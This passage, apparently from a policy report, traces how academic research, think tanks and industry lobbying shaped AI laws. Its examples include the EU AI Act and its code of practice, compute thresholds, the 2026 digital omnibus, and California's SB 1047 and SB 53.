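Technology companies also fund much of the academic research that lawmakers might rely on. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this funding to the tobacco industry's. It cites a former employee of Google's policy department who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy, although Google said policy influence didn't drive its academic partnerships. It also describes academics who published more papers supporting industry positions after receiving funding, and who didn't disclose the money.

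According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. This measure counts a single award the same as years of salary, and it doesn't cover law professors. The paper also criticises a prominent 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy because some of its authors had undisclosed conflicts of interest.

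A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that firms can support academics who already sincerely hold views that suit them, so a company doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Disclosing the funding helps readers judge the work, but a funded professor might have written the same article without the grant. The grant matters more if it gives the professor time, staff and invitations that an equally good critic of the company's position lacks.

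### Lobbying registers

American lobbyists must register and report their clients, their fees and the subjects they lobby on. The number who report work on AI has grown by 265 per cent in three years, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Software and services companies had 1,448 of them in 2025, 30 per cent of the total, which implies about 4,800 altogether. These figures count a lobbyist who worked on one AI clause the same as one who worked only on AI.

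Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In Brussels, senior European Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, and 77 per cent of the meetings they registered on AI that year were with industry. These figures show who had access, but not what anyone asked for in the meetings or whether the officials agreed.

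The registers also leave out many of the ways scholars and think tanks reach lawmakers. Under US law, public testimony, comments on a proposed rule and written answers to an official's specific request don't count as lobbying contacts. RAND says it advised on the executive order in response to requests, and such written advice might never appear in a register.

Powerful executives can also be left off the list of lobbyists, because people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't have to be listed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that in May 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the former White House adviser David Sacks helped talk President Trump out of signing an executive order on AI. A conversation like that can have more influence than the work of many registered lobbyists.

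### Interviews about capture

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn what the registers miss. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, funders, and think-tank and advocacy staff, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei, who conducted the interviews, was a fellow at RAND.

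The interviewees saw a table of ways industry might influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. They named agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, in fifteen interviews, and direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, in thirteen. Influence through academia came up in ten interviews, and control of information, such as withholding details of training data, in nine. The status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in seven. Overloading officials with material, the tactic behind Wagner's idea of information capture, came up in only one.

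These numbers reflect the concerns of a small group of experts, not the relative effect of each channel, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It expects pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers.

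Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, a definition partly adapted from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. A rule that matches a group's wishes isn't enough evidence, because officials may have reached the same view independently, or the rule may benefit both the group and the public. Even the first step is difficult in AI, since the interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

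Newer studies use published material. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a search of news coverage of major AI events that found 27 known patterns of corporate capture. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, which presents the same research, lists among other developments European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's move from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Her change of position is consistent with capture, but Carpenter's test also requires evidence that industry caused it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings with 21 witnesses, looking for shared assumptions about AI that favour the industry. This can reveal agenda-setting that no register records, although people may share an assumption for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

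### Organisations' own claims

Think tanks have to persuade donors that their work matters, so they publish lists of successes. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports on its *Law & Policy* page that the UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation cited one of the institute's blog posts three times. But the institute criticised the white paper for proposing to rely on existing regulators, at first without new legislation. The citations may show that officials found the institute's explanation of the technology useful, but officials didn't follow its advice on the main question.

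The institute also says that the EU AI Act implemented over half of its 18 recommendations "in some form", and that it had argued since 2021 for legal recognition of "affected persons". The Act does cover affected persons in the EU, and it gives some of them a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk AI. These provisions don't show that the institute was their source, because many European civil society groups were asking for similar rights in the same years.

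The institute's best-supported claim is that the Labour opposition formally proposed several amendments on biometrics that the institute had drafted for a UK data protection bill. Parliament didn't adopt them, and the bill lapsed before the 2024 election. If the wording matches, this is clear evidence that legislators used the institute's text, though it had no effect on the law. Few organisations report their failures or their total number of recommendations, and without that information a list of successes can make even an ineffective group look successful.

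The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that its research has "significantly shaped regulatory implementation" in the European Union, but it doesn't name a provision, guideline or official decision that changed as a result, so readers don't know what to look for in the Commission's documents to test the claim. LawAI also says that former participants in its programmes hold senior posts in the US government and the EU AI Office. That would be easier to check, but it wouldn't show that the programmes influenced their later decisions.

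### Who should pay for expertise

The case for outside funding is that governments lack people who understand AI. Without a fellow, an aide may have to rely on a company for technical advice. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. He said he hoped programmes like Horizon's would become unnecessary.

Funders nevertheless influence which questions get studied. A foundation can pay for ten honest studies of catastrophic risk and none of hiring software without influencing their conclusions. Rules like RAND's protect the findings but don't change which topics get funded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress may make only one serious attempt at AI legislation. If so, lawmakers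 may never return to the questions nobody funded. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would let lawmakers discount advice they distrust, but it wouldn't supply the missing research.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for outside research. Public funding has its own problems. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised a federal agency in December 2023 for planning AI safety research grants without announcing a competition. The planned grants reportedly included one to RAND. Government experts can also lose their jobs when the administration changes. The Biden administration had deployed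 more than 200 AI experts across the federal government, and by April 2025 most had gone, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025).

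## The EU AI Act from expert group to code of practice

Researchers tracing influence on the European Union's AI Act can use its drafting history as well as grant records and staff lists. Between 2018 and 2024, an expert group, the European Commission, the national governments in the Council and the European Parliament all produced dated texts, and journalists obtained many of the drafts in between. Researchers can therefore check when a provision first appeared and what scholars and advocacy groups had already published by then.

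### From ethics guidelines to a bill

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that pressure from industry had led it to drop its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. But in June 2019 the group recommended a risk-based approach to regulation and a ban on mass scoring of individuals.

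In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a white paper for consultation. It suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and more than 1,200 people and organisations responded. In April 2021 the Commission turned the suggestions into a bill that would ban a few practices, regulate high-risk uses heavily and leave most AI alone. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines.

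This is instrumental use, and unusually, the lawmaker acknowledged it. But the Commission had chosen the experts and asked for their advice, so the group was hardly an outside influence. The Commission also adopted only the advice that suited a bill. It used the group's definition of AI in the white paper, but in the proposal it substituted one based on a list of programming techniques. It left environmental sustainability, which was part of one of the group's seven requirements, to voluntary codes.

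### Policy theories applied to the Act

Several studies apply policy theories to this history, and three of them are student theses. Cvetkovska's (2021) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda*, used Herweg's European version of the multiple streams framework to explain the April 2021 proposal. In that version, the politics stream is ready when the Commission commits itself to an issue, and a new Commission taking office can open a policy window. Von der Leyen's promise fits both conditions. But the fit is easy to achieve, because a commitment by the Commission is very close to what the theory is supposed to explain.

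In her review of the academic literature, Cvetkovska observes that in 2018 scholars mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, and that regulation specific to AI had become easier to imagine by 2020. If she is right, academics moved towards the idea of an AI law at about the same time as the Commission, rather than persuading it to legislate. This fits the prediction that research affects what a law contains more than whether there is one.

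In a 2022 article on the EU's digital reforms since 2017, Ronit Justo-Hanani compared three explanations: competing economic interests, the structure of the EU's institutions, and domestic preferences. According to Wang's *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), Justo-Hanani found that all three worked together. This is probably true, but it rules out little because it supports every explanation she considered. Her 2022 article also appeared before the hardest bargaining over the Act.

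*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a Leiden master's thesis, compares responses to the 2020 consultation with the final Act, using Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework to classify beliefs. The beliefs formed clusters that cut across companies, civil society and public authorities. Beliefs about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility appeared more visibly in the Act than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to institutional filtering, meaning that EU lawmaking favours ideas that officials can turn into enforceable duties.

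Some of this pattern would appear no matter who had influence, because a statute consists mostly of duties. Lake also says he isn't offering a causal account of influence. Still, his result fits Kingdon's test of technical feasibility.

### General-purpose AI enters the bill

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A large language model has no single purpose, so its developer could have avoided the rules, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have had to comply with all of them.

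Kai Zenner worked on the Act as adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss. His 2024 presentation, *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, describes the law as "conceptually not designed to cover GPAI [general-purpose AI] models". Zenner argued that leaving these models out would free large American companies from regulation and probably increase their hold on the market, while their European customers would risk heavy fines because they lacked the information they needed to comply. He was defending a result he had helped to negotiate, but his account shows that concern about European businesses, as well as dangerous AI, supported the new rules.

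The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had pointed out the gap in its August 2021 response to the proposal. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had served on the expert group. The drafts then changed as follows.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Mentioned, but largely exempt |
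| May 2022 | Draft by France, the next chair | Many of the duties for high-risk systems |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk duties, which the Commission would adapt later |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, at first without penalties |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, and risk management for the most powerful |

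FLI's response came before any of the changes, so a claim that it influenced them passes the first test. But it covers the same subject as the changes without sharing any distinctive duty with them, and FLI was one of about 300 respondents. Companies were also making their case to EU officials. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

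There is clearer evidence of influence from Stanford University. In August 2021, researchers there introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to many tasks. (Self-supervision means learning from raw text or images that nobody has labelled.) Parliament used the term in 2023. The final Act replaced it with "general-purpose AI model", but its definition still refers to training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". A lawyer would be unlikely to choose that phrase independently, so it is strong evidence that the definition descends from Stanford's, perhaps through several other documents.

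Stanford's better-known contribution appeared on 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament adopted its position, so it came too late to shape Parliament's text. Rishi Bommasani and three colleagues graded ten developers on 12 of the requirements that Parliament proposed for foundation models, with up to four points for each. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration that Hugging Face organised, scored 36 out of 48, while the German company Aleph Alpha scored 5. The team concluded that developers could comply if they changed their practices. Negotiators could have used the study to defend the proposed rules in the months that followed.

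### The retreat of late 2023

In November 2023, negotiations between Parliament and the Council almost broke down when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In his undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang tries to explain why Parliament and the Council, which had resisted intense lobbying by large American companies, then weakened the rules. He divides the negotiations into three periods and applies process tracing to draft laws, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings.

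Wang credits smaller European companies, above all France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which became heavily involved in mid-2023. They had channels to their own governments that American companies lacked, their technical claims seemed more credible, and they could present their success as a matter of European technological independence. Powerful member states then adopted their position.

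The order of events supports this account, and so does at least one personal connection. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral. But the three governments had their own reasons to want successful AI companies, and might have resisted the rules anyway. American developers also stood to gain from weaker rules, and their earlier lobbying may have made the governments more receptive to Mistral's arguments. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included an investment, so Mistral's interests weren't entirely separate from those of the American developers.

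Wang also overstates how far lawmakers retreated. He describes the December agreement as imposing limited duties on very few models and only encouraging self-regulation for the rest, but Zenner explains that providers of ordinary models must also produce technical documentation and share information with their customers. The Act partly exempts open-source models from these duties. The three governments wanted codes of conduct and got binding law, although with much lighter duties for most models than Parliament had proposed.

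The rules for general-purpose AI contradict one of the predictions from Kingdon's framework, because officials put the subject into the bill through ordinary committee work, with no crisis to prompt them. France proposed duties for general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and national ambassadors approved the Council's text on 18 November. The release looks like the event that opened the policy window, but the subject was already in the bill by then. It probably does explain why Parliament went further than the Council.

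This also weakens the prediction that research rarely determines which subjects lawmakers take up. Lawmakers took up this subject after outside analysts pointed to a gap and before the public noticed it, although they did so within an existing bill. The rest fits better, since FLI was promoting the change early, and the proposal lost support when the politics changed in 2023 and survived only after negotiators rewrote it.

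### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider can argue that its model doesn't present such risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it.

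Negotiators had discussed a special category for powerful models before they had this number. Zenner lists 11 models that he thought would probably have counted as systemic when he wrote an article on the subject in 2023, among them GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA. A common approximation shows how much the threshold narrowed that group:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

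Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, a seventeenth of the threshold. The largest LLaMA model of early 2023 used about the same number. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but most of the other models on Zenner's list are almost certainly below it.

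Researchers had already proposed using computing power to decide which models need close supervision. In July 2023 a paper on regulating frontier AI, by Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold. President Biden's executive order used the same figure in October. The EU's number is ten times lower and seems to have appeared only in the last weeks of negotiation. When the Commission explained the agreement, it said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This suggests negotiators wanted a number that would cover the strongest existing models, whatever figure the papers used.

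The threshold therefore doesn't fit the prediction that specialists circulate a provision before the policy window opens. The general method came from researchers, but its best-known version dates from more than six months after ChatGPT's release, and the 10^25 figure came later still. Nobody has publicly established who first proposed that figure, so we can't test whether a policy entrepreneur reached the right negotiator in time. Research shaped the provision's form, but politics and the models then on the market probably determined whom it covered.

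Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of danger, because developers learn to get more from the same computation and can improve a model after training. Defenders reply that regulators can estimate compute before a model is finished and that it works as a first filter. More models exceed the threshold each year, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. In guidelines that July, the Commission added a lower figure of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

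### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before using it. The expert group had recommended such assessments in 2019, but the Commission left them out of its proposal. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations called for them to be compulsory, and in June 2023 Parliament included them in its position.

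More than 100 academics signed an open letter that September urging negotiators to keep the assessment. The letter, organised by the Brussels Privacy Hub, called for clear criteria, public summaries, participation by the people affected and a role for independent authorities. The academics also wanted the duty to cover companies as well as public bodies. Negotiators kept the assessment but dropped much of what the letter had requested.

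| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Article 27 and related provisions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nearly all organisations using the listed high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| People affected | Larger organisations had to seek the views of their representatives | The preamble suggests involving them where appropriate |
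| Authorities | Notified during the assessment | Notified of the results |
| Publication | Summaries from public authorities and the largest platforms | Summaries from public authorities, with exceptions |
| No plan to reduce the risks | The organisation may not use the system | No equivalent rule |

A private employer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, usually doesn't have to do an assessment, even though the Act classes such software as high-risk. Francesca Palmiotto traced the protection of rights through the whole legislative process. According to Wang's summary, Palmiotto found that protection rose and fell as the institutions changed the text, and that the final version was less protective than expected.

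The academics can't have been the source of a provision that Parliament had already adopted. They may have helped to save it, but showing this would require evidence from the closed negotiations, such as a negotiator who changed position after reading the letter. Civil society groups are more likely to have put the idea before MEPs. The provision's history fits the prediction that specialists circulate proposals early, but not the prediction that an event opens the window. Wang mentions a Dutch scandal over the misuse of algorithms in welfare as one reason regulators became more alert to such risks. But nothing comparable immediately preceded Parliament's amendment, which went through its committees in the normal way.

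A new method for rights assessments appeared in November 2026. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a four-level scale of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores or averaging. The method is for EU-funded researchers, not yet for the banks and insurers that Article 27 covers. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, had earlier argued for assessing each right separately rather than combining them into one score. The resemblance is only weak evidence that he influenced the method, because other human rights specialists hold the same view.

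### Academics draft the code of practice

The Act describes most general-purpose AI duties briefly, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice to explain how companies can comply. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the drafts. They included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP working at Stanford. The law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard helped lead the group on transparency and copyright.

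Two of the vice-chairs had written research that bore directly on the Act. Bommasani had led Stanford's compliance study, and Anderljung had led the paper that suggested a computing threshold. They were now drafting the code of practice themselves, while researchers elsewhere depend on aides to borrow from their work. Their appointment also suggests that measuring influence by publications can mislead, since an article may matter more because it leads officials to hire its author than because of what they take from it.

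Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the chairs' drafts, and the companies that would have to follow the code attended separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised those workshops as privileged access. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, then the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

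The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies should assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, leaving four compulsory ones: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The final version kept these four but also required companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for other systemic risks. On copyright, the March draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out how datasets they obtained from others had been collected, but the final code omitted this commitment.

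These changes reduced what companies had to do, as the companies had wanted. But the four remaining risks are also the ones that frontier AI researchers discuss most, and several of the chairs came from that field, so either company influence or the chairs' background could explain the changes. Comparing written comments with successive drafts might distinguish between these explanations, although it would miss conversations in the workshops.

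The Commission and the member states approved the code as adequate in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### The digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing the Act little more than a year after it entered into force. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Parliament approved the negotiated version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI would have begun to apply.

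Those rules now apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The same law replaced companies' duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to support their learning. It also extended several concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Article 27 remains, but now applies from December 2027, and organisations may now reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

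Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It had a clear focusing event. Around the beginning of 2026, after the Commission had made its proposal, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many governments had not set up their enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The preamble to the new law refers to consultations,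 data and experience that stakeholders had shared, but names no studies.

The political argument owed more to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called for simpler rules, but academics also made detailed proposals. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and had support from the German AI Association, an industry body. It recommended adjusting deadlines, helping small companies and leaving more high-risk AI in products to sector-specific laws. The final regulation included measures on all three. The published study can't have inspired the Commission's proposal, which its preface mentions, but the team had issued an earlier white paper.

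It might have influenced the final text. Negotiators added a provision moving AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery rules, which is the kind of sectoral approach that Hacker and colleagues favoured. The Commission's title listed amendments to the AI Act and an aviation law, and the final title added the machinery law. The timing is consistent with their influence, but machinery makers also wanted the change. Zenner recalls that researchers and lawyers began warning in the summer of 2021 that the Act would overlap with other laws, and he lists the machinery rules as an example. Lawmakers acted on that warning five years later, when competitiveness had become a priority, much as Kingdon would have expected.

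Reactions to the new law were mostly unfavourable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought Brussels had mainly bought itself time. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the wider deregulation effort too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

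The rules for general-purpose AI came through almost unchanged, which counts against the prediction that the same research fails when the politics change. The rules had applied since August 2025, and a year later, as planned, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that broke them. Lawmakers also kept the 10^25 threshold. This may be because they were trying to simplify the Act, not repeal it, and the missing standards affected only high-risk systems. Inertia may also have helped, as it did in the American city departments that kept new wording in letters they already sent. The largest developers had spent a year adapting to the rules, and most had signed the code.

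The code lost some potential legal force because the Commission can no longer give it general validity across the EU through a legal act, and must instead publish an assessment of whether it is adequate. Unlike following an official European standard, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. But by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models and was still directing companies to the code that Bengio, Schaake and their colleagues had written.

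## Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He then commissioned a report from outside experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower bill by the same state senator. The two bills are the closest thing in AI law to a comparison between a bill with an expert report behind it and one without, but the comparison is imperfect because the bill's contents, the companies' positions and national politics all changed during that year.

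### SB 1047 and the veto

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it or help write and promote it. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the author of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, and had published an outline of it in September 2023. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth-led group now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Their help was a legislative subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe.

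The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises its requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. The developer couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train one. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If a model caused death, injury or damage, the penalty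 could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it. The maximum would therefore have been at least $10 million for any covered model, and three times as much for repeat offenders.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Many opponents feared that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with openly released models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against it in *Fortune* that August. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill. Anthropic said after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

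In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. He also refused to accept "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

### The expert report

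For that analysis, Newsom turned to Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had campaigned against the bill Newsom had just vetoed. The lead writers were Scott Singer of Carnegie and Rishi Bommasani, who had led Stanford's study of compliance with the EU AI Act. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June.

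In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill. They mainly argued that governments know too little about frontier models and should first adopt policies that produce evidence. They cited an index on which major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. They also compared AI with tobacco and oil, whose producers hid what they knew about the harm their products caused, but acknowledged that many AI companies publish safety information voluntarily.

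The group recommended that developers disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing and the effects of their models. It called for legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a dangerous flaw. It suggested that whistleblower laws could cover contractors and reports of conduct that is risky but legal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. The group favoured compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms. It wanted the thresholds that decide who is covered to match a policy's purpose and be easy to change.

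The responses had some effect on the final version. The group added discussions of whistleblowers who aren't employees and of the First Amendment problems that compulsory disclosure can raise. In comments on the draft published by LawAI (2025), its staff argued that insurance should complement clear liability for harm, not replace it, but the group's list of changes doesn't mention liability. The group also summarised the responses without naming anyone, so readers can't tell from the report whose arguments prompted a change.

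### SB 53 before and after the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with the whistleblower protections and CalCompute provisions salvaged from SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition (*SB 53*), and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. On 9 July, 22 days after the working group's final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a much broader transparency bill. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, described the amendments in a press release as codifying the group's recommendations.

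| | Until June 2025 | July 2025 | Signed law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | None | Large developers publish a plan, and a report on each new model | Same, with simpler reports and a duty to comply with the plan |
| Outside assessment | None | Developers disclose what access outside testers had; audits from 2030 | Developers disclose how far outside testers were involved; no audits |
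| Incident reports | None | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | Same, covering employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety risks |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's overall resemblance to the working group's report is weak evidence of influence, because SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, audits and incident reports. Senator Scott Wiener's office also described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Wiener could therefore have written most of the bill's July text without the working group.

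Some details are harder to explain that way. The July text required the attorney general, when updating the definition of a covered developer, to consider how early a company can know that it is covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the same three considerations in the same order, calling them determination time, measurability and external verifiability. The July text also required developers to disclose how much time and access they had given outside testers, whether the testers were independent, and whether the company limited what the testers could reveal. The working group had called for clarity on these points. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had listed similar advantages of computing thresholds in 2024, so the first match may have an older source. But the committee's July analysis quotes the report's passage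 on thresholds when it explains the bill, and together the two matches are close to proof that the bill drew on the report.

The signed law keeps the first of these details as guidance for the state's Department of Technology, which recommends updates to the legislature each year. Legislators reduced the second to a general statement of how much outside evaluators were involved.

The Assembly committee added audits in July and presented them as carrying out the group's advice on third-party assessment. This was a loose reading, because the group mentioned auditors but mostly wanted thousands of independent researchers to be free to test models, and it valued their lack of commercial ties to developers. The committee's auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan. Neither committee analysis lists any protection for independent researchers among the bill's provisions.

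The September analysis states openly that legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" from groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. They dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies withhold from the public their assessments of models used only internally. But they also strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Several kinds of incident now count only if someone is hurt, a concession consistent with the working group's report, which had advised starting with a narrow list.

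### The threshold of 10^26 operations

SB 53, now law in California, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anderljung and co-authors suggested that figure in 2023, and President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, used it soon afterwards. SB 1047 took it up in 2024. AI researchers usually count only floating-point operations, but the order referred to "integer or floating-point operations". Both California bills repeat that phrase, so the order was almost certainly their immediate source. The order's drafters may have taken the number from the literature, perhaps through RAND's staff, but no public draft confirms this.

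By the same approximation that puts Chinchilla far below the EU's threshold, a model with one trillion parameters would cross California's line at about 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

(The committee's analyses describe the threshold as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. The bill itself counts total operations.)

Bommasani and colleagues list several objections to compute thresholds besides the efficiency gains that critics of the EU's threshold cite. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of computing power. Training compute is also a poor indicator of how many people use a model or for what. Developers increasingly use computing power while a model is answering rather than while it is learning, and a small model can acquire abilities by training on a larger one's output. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher,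 had argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support such thresholds. Still, a company can estimate compute in advance, unlike a model's dangers or popularity.

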